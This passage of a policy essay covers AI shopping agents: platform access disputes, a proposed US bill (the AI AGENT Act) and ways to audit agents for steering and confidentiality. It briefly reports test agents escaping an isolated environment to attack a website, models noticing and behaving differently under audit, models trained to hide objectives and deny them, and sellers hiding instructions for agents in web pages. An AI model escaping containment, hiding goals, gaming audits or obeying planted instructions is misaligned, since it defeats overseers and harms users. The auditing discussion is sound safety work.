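Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". California law gives the comparison some support by requiring delivery apps to get a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. But that rule mostly protects small restaurants from large apps, whereas Amazon is the largest online shop in the US. Amazon also doesn't always ask other shops before sending its own agent to them. Its Buy for Me feature uses an agent to buy from other companies' websites, and early in 2026 some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without permission, although it lets them opt out.

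Security is a better reason to refuse agents. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta says that Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Even if Meta is right, a shop can't easily tell an agent from a thief when an unidentified program logs in with a customer's password.

Agents can also do serious damage. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), about 700 agents carried out the attack. The attack supports requiring agents to identify themselves, so that a platform can cut off one that misbehaves. Barring Muse from a shop would not have prevented it, however, because no customer had authorised the agents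 involved.

Agents may also cost more to serve than people do, since a program can check a price thousands of times an hour. A platform could recover that cost with a fee for heavy use.

Lost advertising income is the hardest cost to assess. Perplexity calls the lawsuit an attempt to protect Amazon's advertising and upselling, and Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024. Amazon replies that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Some shoppers would miss those pages, and Amazon might raise its prices or its fees to sellers if agents cut its advertising income. Still, a customer who sends a friend to a shop with a list does the shop no wrong, even though the friend walks past the displays. Protecting a platform's advertising income seems a poor reason to let the platform decide who may shop for Ruth.

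### WhatsApp and the Digital Markets Act

Meta wants Muse to be able to access other companies' shops, but it has kept other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. In October 2025 it announced terms that banned general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's service for businesses, starting in January 2026. A hotel could still use AI to answer guests' questions, and Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta argued that chatbots strained systems built for other purposes and that people could use those chatbots elsewhere.

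Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December 2025, and the European Commission opened its own case the same month. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a fee. The Commission then used interim measures to order Meta to reopen WhatsApp. It can impose such measures before finishing an investigation if it sees an apparent breach of competition law and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. This power suits a market where many people are choosing their first agent, because a company shut out for several years may never catch up. The order came less than a year after the ban took effect, whereas the Commission took seven years to fine Google over its shopping service. But interim measures are provisional, and Meta could still win the case.

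The Commission brought the case under general competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act also covers WhatsApp, and its messaging rule requires Meta to connect WhatsApp with other messaging services on request, so that people can write to each other across apps. That rule was not written for an assistant offered as a contact inside WhatsApp.

Other duties in the Act help agents more. The maker of a designated operating system must give other companies free access to the features its own services use. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify what this means for Google's Android and the AI services that compete with Gemini. Users must be able to change certain defaults, including the assistant. They can also have their data sent continuously to a company they authorise, so an agent could see what its user had bought on Amazon's marketplace. None of these duties clearly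 requires Amazon to let the agent place orders.

The Act lists "virtual assistants" among the services it can cover, and its definition includes software that handles requests and gives access to other services, which describes an agent fairly well. But the duties apply only after the Commission designates a service, normally once it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. As of early 2026, the Commission had not designated any AI assistant. Designation would not guarantee compliance either. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that the Act's rules on connecting services have been difficult to enforce against Apple and Meta.

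### What the AI AGENT Act would require of platforms

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would require large platforms to let a user's agent act in her account, a duty that is missing on both sides of the Atlantic. Warner released a draft on 29 June and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The two versions seem very close. Both have the same official title and are 25 pages long, and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill matches the draft on the main points.

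The bill's prospects are uncertain. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Republican Josh Hawley joined Warner and another Democrat on the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025), an earlier bill about switching between communications services. If the AI AGENT Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Warner will have to introduce it again.

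A right to delegate would let each user of a large platform appoint one or more "custodial user agents", software that she expressly authorises to deal with the platform for her. The permission would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The agent could shop, post and change account settings "on the same terms as a user", but it would get no access that she lacks.

The duty covers any product with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the US in any month of the past year. Amazon's store would almost certainly qualify. ChatGPT probably would too, because the draft includes AI services, though lawyers could argue over whether people who pay nothing are "customers". The duty wouldn't cover the hotel in Lyon, which could still refuse Ruth's agent.

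Platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. They could limit heavy use or charge for it, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Amazon would struggle to include lost advertising revenue in such a fee. Platforms also could not change their interface or terms with the purpose or substantial effect of unreasonably undermining agents' access.

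Under an equal-access rule, a platform that connects its own agent to its services would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent connection. If Amazon's Alexa could reorder printer ink in one step, Amazon couldn't make a rival agent such as Muse go through six screens to do the same.

*Grounds for refusal.* A platform could refuse an agent if the provider had not registered with the FTC, if the agent repeatedly helped with fraud, or if the user had withdrawn her permission. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's privacy and security standards, but it would have to file those standards with the FTC for publication and explain each refusal. The provider would have 14 days (a provisional figure) to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC.

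The FCC used similar reasoning in *Carterfone*, but AT&T still delayed competitors for years by raising safety concerns. The draft leaves platforms some room to do the same. The platform writes the standards, and the FTC could overturn a refusal only if it was arbitrary or the platform's own information did not support it. The draft also sets no deadline for deciding an appeal. A large provider could wait for a decision, but a startup that lost access to Amazon for six months might run out of money.

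The bill might not help Perplexity much either. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser, as Comet's does. It is written for agents that connect through a separate channel. Amazon could perhaps provide such a channel and keep blocking Comet everywhere else.

### What agents would owe in return

An agent that used this access would owe its user duties that no contract or consent could waive. It could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not hand its authority to another company's agent without her express permission, and the other agent would then owe her the same duties. It would also have to record its actions in real time and show her the records on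 request, though whether anyone can verify such records is a separate problem.

Choosing the $190 hotel for its commission would break the first of these duties, because Ruth would pay $20 a night more. But Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* allows affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, as long as the agent does not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's. A provider could take a commission on the $170 hotel, for example. This rule is reasonable in principle but harder to enforce than a ban on commissions, because the FTC would have to show that the hotel that paid the commission was worse for Ruth.

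The limits on data are stricter than section 222's, because the user could not waive them. An agent could use personal data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale. The draft defines the protected data as information linked to any "specific person", so it would seem to cover Daniel's hospital appointment when the agent reads about it in Ruth's mail. Most proposals give correspondents less protection. But Daniel might have trouble enforcing the limits, because the draft provides for complaints from users, platforms and agents, and he may be none of these.

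Providers, including people who run an agent only for themselves, would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the interfaces. The FTC could let them register by attesting to their own compliance. It could also recognise independent bodies to certify agents. A certified agent would be presumed to comply, but the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, although it could still depend on the industry as a whole.

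The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek fines. It can already ask for more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of a consumer protection rule, and the draft counts every affected user as a separate violation. A provider that steered a thousand users to the $190 hotel for one night would earn $19,000 in commission and risk a fine of more than $50 million. Isolated violations might go unpunished, because the draft expressly attributes an agent's conduct to its provider only where there is a "pattern or practice". Ruth could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no right to sue.

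The table matches the main provisions with the older rules they resemble.

| Provision | Who must comply | Closest older rule |
|---|---|---|
| Let users appoint an agent of their choice | Platform | *Carterfone*'s right to attach one's own device |
| Admit agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms | Platform | Carriers' duties to connect with each other and charge reasonable rates |
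| Give rivals access equivalent to the platform's own agent's | Platform | The ban on undue preference in section 202 |
| Publish fees and security standards | Platform | Carriers' public filing of rates |
| Do not profit at the user's expense | Agent | A fiduciary's duty of loyalty |
| Act as a prudent person would | Agent | A representative's duty of care |
| Keep records and do not pass on authority | Agent | A representative's duties to account for its work and to do it personally |
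| Use data only for the service | Agent | Section 222, and a representative's duty of confidentiality |

Goodman traces the access rules to *Carterfone* and the right to keep one's telephone number, and traces the agents' duties to Balkin and Zittrain's information fiduciaries. The draft bill places most of the carrier duties on platforms and a duty of loyalty on agents. It would not require Ruth's provider to accept every customer, perform every lawful task or treat hotels alike. A company such as OpenAI could have both sets of duties, but it would owe the carrier duties to other agents, not to hotels, because those agents need access to ChatGPT.

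### What the bill leaves open

*Mistakes.* Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks her agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The bill does not decide whether she, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear the loss, or when an agent's purchase legally binds its user. Existing payment law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but this may not help her, because a bank could argue that she authorised the purchase by giving her agent the card. The draft would set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' mistakes and misuse. The group would consider harm to businesses and the government, but the draft does not mention harm to users.

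*Manipulation by sellers.* The bill regulates platforms and agents, but not the sellers whose pages agents read. Some sellers will write for agents as they now write for search engines, and Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting a product's description could raise its sales to agents. Others may hide instructions in a page to make an agent spend money or reveal personal data. Davis Wright Tremaine expects persuasion and interference to be hard to distinguish. Lawmakers could start by banning the clearest case, instructions to agents that human visitors can't see. A hotel could then describe its soundproofing in wording meant for agents, but couldn't hide an instruction to book in its page.

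*Independence of the regulator.* In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Goodman thinks parts of the bill, especially registration, may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. A provider removed from the register would lose its guaranteed access to every large platform, so an administration could use removal to punish a company it disliked. This is plausible, since a judge found in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic. Congress could require the FTC to get a court's approval before removing a provider, but allow short emergency suspensions of agents that are attacking platforms or stealing data.

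### Taking one's history to another agent

The right to appoint an agent also makes it easier to replace one. Ruth could withdraw her old agent's permission and authorise a new one, and the platform would have to accept the change. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) lists this freedom to change agents among the bill's aims. But the new agent would lack what the old one had learned about Ruth.

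The draft gives Ruth only part of it. Her old agent would have to show her a record of what it did, such as which hotels it booked, but the draft does not clearly entitle her to its notes on what she likes. She might do better if she used ChatGPT. If it counts as a large platform, she could appoint a competing agent to act in her account, and that agent could read any saved memories she can see. Agents with fewer than 50 million customers would not have to admit competing agents, so the rule would do more to help people leave the largest provider than a small one.

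The GDPR, a European law, already lets people get the personal data they have provided to a company in a common machine-readable format, and have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. Regulators interpret this as covering what people did as well as what they typed, but not what a company inferred, which may be the most useful part for an agent. If Ruth told her agent that she sleeps badly near main roads, the right would cover that information, but not if the agent inferred it from the hotels she rejected.

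Much of what an agent remembers is ordinary text, so moving it is technically easier than moving a telephone number, which required telephone companies to coordinate how they routed calls. In 2026 Anthropic offered new users a prompt to paste into their old chatbot. The chatbot then lists what it remembers about them, and they can copy the list into Claude. This works without a law or a shared format, but only if the old provider lets its chatbot answer fully.

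An agent's memory also contains other people's information. If Ruth moves everything, her new provider learns about Daniel's hospital appointment, much as the Cambridge Analytica quiz exposed data about the friends of people who took it. A right to move an agent's memory should cover Ruth's preferences, bookings and instructions by default, and leave out what the old agent knows about her correspondents unless the new one needs it for a task she has given it.

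## How the duties could be audited

Ruth can check that her agent booked the right nights, but not whether a commission influenced its choice of hotel or whether anyone at the provider read her mail. An auditor might be able to check these things, but only after someone has turned each duty into a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests this method for AI safety, with outside evaluators trying to verify or disprove a developer's claims about its systems. For example, a provider could replace "our agent is neutral", which is too vague to disprove, with "our agent picks this hotel equally often whether or not it pays us".

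| Duty | A claim someone could test | Who could test it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve all comers | The provider refuses only the customers and tasks on its published list | Regulators, researchers | Test accounts; records of refusals |
| Treat users equally | Users on the same plan who make the same request get equally good results | Regulators, researchers | Test accounts with different histories |
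| Neutrality toward hotels | The agent's choice stays the same when a different hotel pays | Regulators, with the provider's help | A way to change who pays |
| Confidentiality | Only the software doing the errand can read the user's data | Security researchers, auditors | The server software, or logs of staff access |
| Non-interference | What the agent sent and bought matches what the user ordered | The user | A signed record of each step |

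### Changing who profits

A paired test compares two requests that are identical except for one detail. Investigators of housing discrimination have long sent out pairs of applicants who differ only in race, and the Airbnb experiment did much the same with names. To test an agent's neutrality, the auditor changes who profits. The auditor runs Ruth's request with the $190 hotel paying a 10% commission and again with it paying nothing, keeping the prices, reviews and mailbox the same. If the agent reliably picks that hotel more often when it pays, the commission is the cause, and the auditor can establish this without deciding which hotel is best.

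One pair of runs proves very little, because agents give different answers to the same question. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI services three times each. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only about 18% of their recommended products, although some of the difference arose because ChatGPT named the same product in different ways.

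So how many runs does an auditor need? Suppose the agent picks the $190 hotel 50% of the time when no commission is at stake, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 55%. By convention, the test should wrongly flag a neutral agent only 5% of the time (the significance level) and should catch a real rise of this size 80% of the time (the power). The number of runs in each arm, meaning with and without the commission, is then:

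(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference the auditor wants to be able to detect. The two arms together need about 3,120 runs. At EY's estimate of $1.20 for a complex task, they would cost about $3,700, which a regulator could afford.

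Smaller effects take many more runs to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,200 runs in each arm, or $94,000 for the whole test. A provider might still find such a small rise worthwhile. Over a million one-night bookings, one percentage point is 10,000 of them, which would bring in an extra $190,000 at $19 each.

These numbers assume that the runs are independent, which is rarely true in real tests. An auditor might write 78 prompts and run each one 20 times to reach 1,560. But 20 answers to one prompt tend to be similar, so they provide less information about the agent than answers to 20 different prompts would. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ measures the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 runs per prompt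 and a ρ of 0.1, the auditor needs 2.9 times as many runs, or about 4,500 in each arm. Using the same prompts in both arms removes part of this problem, but commissions may still affect the answers to some prompts more than others.

Personalisation further increases the number of runs an audit needs. An agent could steer only users whose mail suggests that an employer is paying, and an average over all users might hide this. To find out whether steering is five percentage points worse for business travellers than for students, an auditor would need about 12,500 runs, divided among tests of both groups with and without the commission. The test accounts would also need believable histories. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used logged-out sessions with no history, which made the services easier to compare but could not have revealed this kind of steering.

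Auditors also can't safely combine results from before and after a model update. Allouah and colleagues saw a model's preference for one part of a web page reverse when Google replaced a preview version. If a provider updated its agent every month, testing each version at the basic size for a year would take about 37,000 runs. Auditors should alternate between the two arms throughout the test so that an unannounced update affects both equally.

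### Who can run a paired test

Access is a bigger obstacle than money, because an outsider can't change who pays the provider. The provider would have to give the auditor a copy of its agent that lets the auditor switch commissions on and off. The copy should be complete, including the agent's search tools and shop catalogues. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says of AI testing in general that someone who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

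Testing through a provider's developer interface, as the Autorité de la concurrence did, isn't a reliable substitute either. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and its developer interface less than a second apart, and the answers shared only 12% of their source websites on average. The developer interface did reveal, unlike the website, that ChatGPT's search returned about 37 pages per question while the answer cited only about three. An auditor who sees only the citations therefore misses most of what the agent found.

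Without the provider's help, researchers can look for natural experiments. If a hotel starts paying commission in March, they can compare the change in how often the agent recommends it with the change for similar hotels that paid nothing. They need to know which hotels pay and when they started, so a law requiring providers to publish a dated list of commissions would be useful even if no travellers read it.

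Both methods can miss steering that is built into the model, as can happen when the provider releases whichever version earned more commission. Such a model would keep steering users the same way after the auditor switched the commission off, so the two arms would look the same. To catch this, an auditor would have to examine how the provider chooses which version to release, and whether the staff who choose saw commission figures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues similarly that many safety risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

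An agent can also steer users through the questions it asks. If it asks Ruth whether she would enjoy a rooftop bar but not whether she minds traffic noise, her answers will lead to the hotel with the bar. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) recommends studying a shopping agent's questions as well as its answers. In a paired test, that would mean counting how often the agent asks each question with and without the commission.

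Models often suspect that they are being tested. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that one model considered this possibility in 96% of runs in a test published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026. An agent that recognises an audit might behave better than usual, and so might a provider that recognises an auditor's account. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory tests for years because their software detected the tests and cut emissions, until researchers measured the cars on the road. Auditors of agents should therefore use accounts that look ordinary, request errands that people really run, and keep the timing secret. They should then compare the results with anonymous statistics from real bookings, since a large gap would suggest that the agent or the provider had noticed the test.

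### Looking for hidden objectives

Auditors can also examine the model itself for a preference trained into it. In an exercise published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. The model learned to exploit odd biases in the system that graded its answers, such as higher scores for recipes that included chocolate. Four teams investigated the model for up to three days, knowing only that something might be wrong. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model as a customer would, did not find it.

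Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of investigation on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time when the investigator used ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time when it used the best tool. With this tool, a helper model wrote many fragments of plain text for the tested model to continue, outside the usual chat format.

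Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse than this. That seems to conflict with the 2025 exercise, but the successful teams in that exercise also had the training data. Consumer products generally don't let users feed raw text to a model, so both results suggest that auditors need more access than a customer has.

These experiments give some reason to think auditors could detect steering. The investigator reliably found self-promotion just by chatting with the model, because it appeared in everyday answers. An auditor looking for commercial bias would also know roughly what to look for, while this investigator had to consider every possible kind of misbehaviour. But the best tool's advantage depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Among models with the stricter of two kinds of secrecy training, the tool succeeded 82.6% of the time on those that had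 learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, but gave little advantage on those that had learned from example conversations. Each success could also come with nine wrong guesses, so the method is better for deciding where to investigate than for proving that a provider broke the law.

### Checking who can read the data

The strongest way to audit confidentiality is to build a service so that the company running it can't read users' data, and then let each user's phone check that it works that way. Apple has offered such a service, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Google's Private AI Compute and the Private Processing system that Meta built for WhatsApp use the same principle. In Apple's version, the check has six steps:

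1. Apple publishes the software its servers run and enters a fingerprint of it in a public log. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the software, and even a tiny change to the software produces a different code. Outsiders would notice if Apple altered or deleted an old entry.
2. When a server starts, a security chip computes the fingerprint of the software that is actually loading.
3. The chip signs a statement that contains this fingerprint and the server's own encryption key. This step is called remote attestation. An ordinary computer can't forge the signature, because the chip's signing key is locked inside it.
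4. The phone verifies the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the public log. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only a server that passed the check can read it. Another company relays it, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
6. The server answers and erases the request.

Apple also designed the software so that its staff cannot log in and look at requests. If Ruth's agent ran on such a system, she would depend much less on her provider's promises. RCA Global's customers in the 1950s had no comparable way to learn that the company was copying their telegrams for the government.

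But attestation only identifies the software, so somebody competent still has to inspect it to check that it is harmless. Apple publishes source code for only some parts, and researchers have to reverse-engineer the rest from the compiled code that the servers run.

The hardware's security can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets, including attestation keys, from servers with Intel and AMD security features. An attacker with an attestation key could make an insecure machine look secure. The attack requires physical access to the server, so distant hackers couldn't use it against Ruth, but the company that owns the building might be able to.

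Attestation covers only what happens on the attested server. It doesn't cover the hotel's copy of a message the agent sends, or Daniel's email in Ruth's ordinary mailbox. An agent that remembers Ruth also has to store its notes somewhere, so the server can't erase everything after each request. Her phone could hold the key to those notes and release it to attested servers only while the agent is working. Meta's planned version of Muse, which is supposed to encrypt everything with a key that only the user has, would need something like this to be checkable.

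Attestation also doesn't show that an agent chooses fairly, because a biased model has a fingerprint too. It could still help with neutrality, since an auditor could publish the fingerprint of the version it tested and Ruth's phone could check that she was using that version. This would stop a provider from giving auditors a less biased version than it gives users, but not from releasing software that behaves differently when it detects an audit.

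Most agents probably still run on servers whose owners can read the data, so auditors need other methods for them. They can examine the company's logs of which employees opened which conversations and why. They can also test from outside the company, using two accounts that match except that one contains emails about an invented illness. If only that account starts to show advertisements for treatments, someone is using the mail for advertising. Researchers at Columbia University used a similar method in 2014 to work out which emails triggered which advertisements in Gmail. Such tests can expose misuse but can't rule it out, because a provider might be using the mail for something that wouldn't show up in a test account, such as training.

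### Comparing what was ordered with what was done

Non-interference is the easiest duty for a user to audit because she knows what she ordered. She needs a record that the provider can't secretly change.

Suppose Ruth's phone signs her order: one room in Lyon, two nights, under $200, refundable. A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a text and whether it has changed since. The agent logs every step, such as the pages it opens, the messages it sends and the payments it makes. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting or editing an old entry breaks the chain. The provider sends the latest fingerprint to Ruth's phone as the agent works, so the provider can't replace the whole chain later. The hotel signs its confirmation, and a program on Ruth's phone compares it with her order to detect mismatches, such as a nonrefundable room.

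Parts of this already exist. Email systems routinely sign outgoing messages so that the recipient's system can detect changes made in transit. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, users sign what they want an agent to buy. With records like these, Primrose could have shown at once which office changed his "bay" to "buy".

However, signatures can't make a record complete. If the agent hid an email from Daniel and the provider's software didn't log it, the chain of signatures would still look intact. Checking the agent's record against the mailbox's own list of messages would reveal some gaps. Records also don't help much when the order was vague. If an agent chose the $190 hotel for the commission, its record would still match Ruth's order because the price was under $200.

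Goodman raises a deeper objection to laws that depend on records, such as the AI AGENT Act. She argues that reliable records of what an agent did and why would require new technical standards, and that trustworthy explanations of an agent's reasoning don't exist yet. When several agents deal with each other, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible. She also thinks self-preferencing may be difficult to distinguish from an honest mistake about what the user wants. If the agent says it chose the famous hotel because Ruth "values reliability", nobody can be sure that was the reason.

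She is right about individual bookings, which paired testing can't settle. Suppose an audit finds that a commission raises a hotel's share from 50% to 55%. Out of 1,000 users, about 550 now get that hotel, including about 50 who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If Ruth is one of the 550, the chance that the commission decided her booking is about one in eleven, which is too low to win her a lawsuit. But a regulator doesn't need to know which 50 users the provider steered. The test shows that money changed the results, and the regulator could fine the provider or make it pay a small refund to all 550. Neutrality audits therefore suit regulatory enforcement much better than lawsuits by users.

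Goodman thinks lawmakers can set requirements before the technology is ready, if institutions exist to advance it. The technology for recording an agent's actions is close to ready, and lawmakers could require such records now. Requiring an agent to give its reasons would be premature, because providers would probably comply by having the agent write plausible-sounding ones.

### Who should do the auditing

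A private certification body is the least disruptive kind of auditor. It checks a provider against a standard and issues a certificate, which the AI AGENT Act would treat as evidence of compliance. But certifiers usually depend on fees from the companies they certify. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The economist Benjamin Edelman had earlier found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one, though this may be because dishonest websites had more to gain from a seal.

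Regulators can test agents without an invitation and publish what they find, as the Autorité de la concurrence and Arcep have done in France, though only from outside. European law now gives regulators more power over OpenAI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that at the end of August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brought it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must therefore undergo independent audits and give qualified researchers access to data. The Act makes the company pay for the audits, though it also sets rules on the auditor's independence.

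Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company while it trains and uses its models, have the deepest access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees have equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They can't see customers' data or legally privileged material, and they normally can't see the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand the removal of information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them. METR can say publicly how much access it had.

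METR's reviews of Anthropic show the value and limits of this. In October, METR reported that confidential material had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version of a risk report suggested. That review was done under earlier terms that still gave Anthropic a veto, which it didn't use. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds. METR can therefore disagree with Anthropic in public, but readers can't always check its reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms let Anthropic redact anything non-public, which is broader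 than the categories in its October announcement.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks to study OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's report will list the requests OpenAI refused, and the board committee that oversees safety will get an uncensored copy. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people for four months. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*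 that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. He welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce also says that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

| Auditor | What it examines | Who pays | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
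| Private certifier | Compliance with a standard | Usually the provider | Often little more than the certificate |
| French regulators | Answers and sources, from outside | The public | Its methods and results |
| Auditor of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act | Compliance with the Act | OpenAI | A report, which OpenAI releases without confidential parts |
| METR at Anthropic | Severe risks, incidents and safeguards | Still under discussion; METR may fund part itself | Its own analysis, subject to redactions |
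| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Results on released models, subject to redactions |

The embedded evaluators are looking for dangers such as models that deceive their developers, and none of them is checking whether hotels can buy recommendations. An evaluator of carrier duties would need commission contracts, records of how the provider tested changes to its rankings, and logs of who read users' mail. Anthropic's exclusion of customer data is sensible for studying catastrophic risks, but it would prevent a proper audit of confidentiality.

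Who should pay the evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses deploy AI, to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no common rules yet on what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The company plans to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators.

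Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is a good guide to what carrier duties would need, except that banks must admit their examiners by law, whereas an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement. A regulator could run cheap paired tests on every large provider and send examiners inside only when a result looks suspicious. It should repeat the test first, because at a 5% significance level, about one in twenty neutral providers will fail by chance.

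### Records that auditors need and users fear

The records needed to audit an agent also make its users easier to spy on. A full log of Ruth's errand would include her travel plans, her doctor's reminder and Daniel's hospital appointment. Police could seek it with a warrant, and the hotel could demand it in a lawsuit. A service like Apple's protects her by erasing each request, but that also erases the evidence she would need if the agent changed her message.

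Auditors can test neutrality without exposing anyone's secrets by running paired tests with invented people, such as a fictional traveller with a fictional mailbox. The provider could also keep a record of each real booking that lists the hotels the agent considered, their prices, the commissions and the final choice, but no names or messages. These records would still need care, since a rare combination of town and dates might identify someone.

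For non-interference, the full log could stay on Ruth's phone, while the provider kept only a fingerprint of each entry. If Ruth complained, she could show the auditor the relevant entries, and the auditor could use the fingerprints to confirm that she hadn't edited them. The software would need to add random characters to each entry before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise anyone who obtained the fingerprints could test guesses, such as the names of nearby hospitals, until one matched. Ruth would also need a backup of the log in case she lost her phone.

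An auditor can check confidentiality mostly from records of who looked at user data, without seeing the data itself. An entry such as "employee 4127 opened a conversation at 3.15 pm to investigate fraud" reveals little about the user. Checking whether fraud was the real reason may require reading the conversation, which an auditor could do for a small random sample, under the same secrecy rules as the provider's staff.

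The conflict is hardest to avoid when the auditor has to judge what people wrote. An auditor has to read the conversation to decide whether a provider was right to report a user to the police, or whether an agent wrongly refused a request, so the provider has to keep readable records for a while. The law could limit these records to cases where the provider refused a request, closed an account or made a report, and require the provider to delete them once the time for complaints has passed. Courts would also have to respect those limits, because a preservation order like the one in the New York Times's lawsuit would override them.
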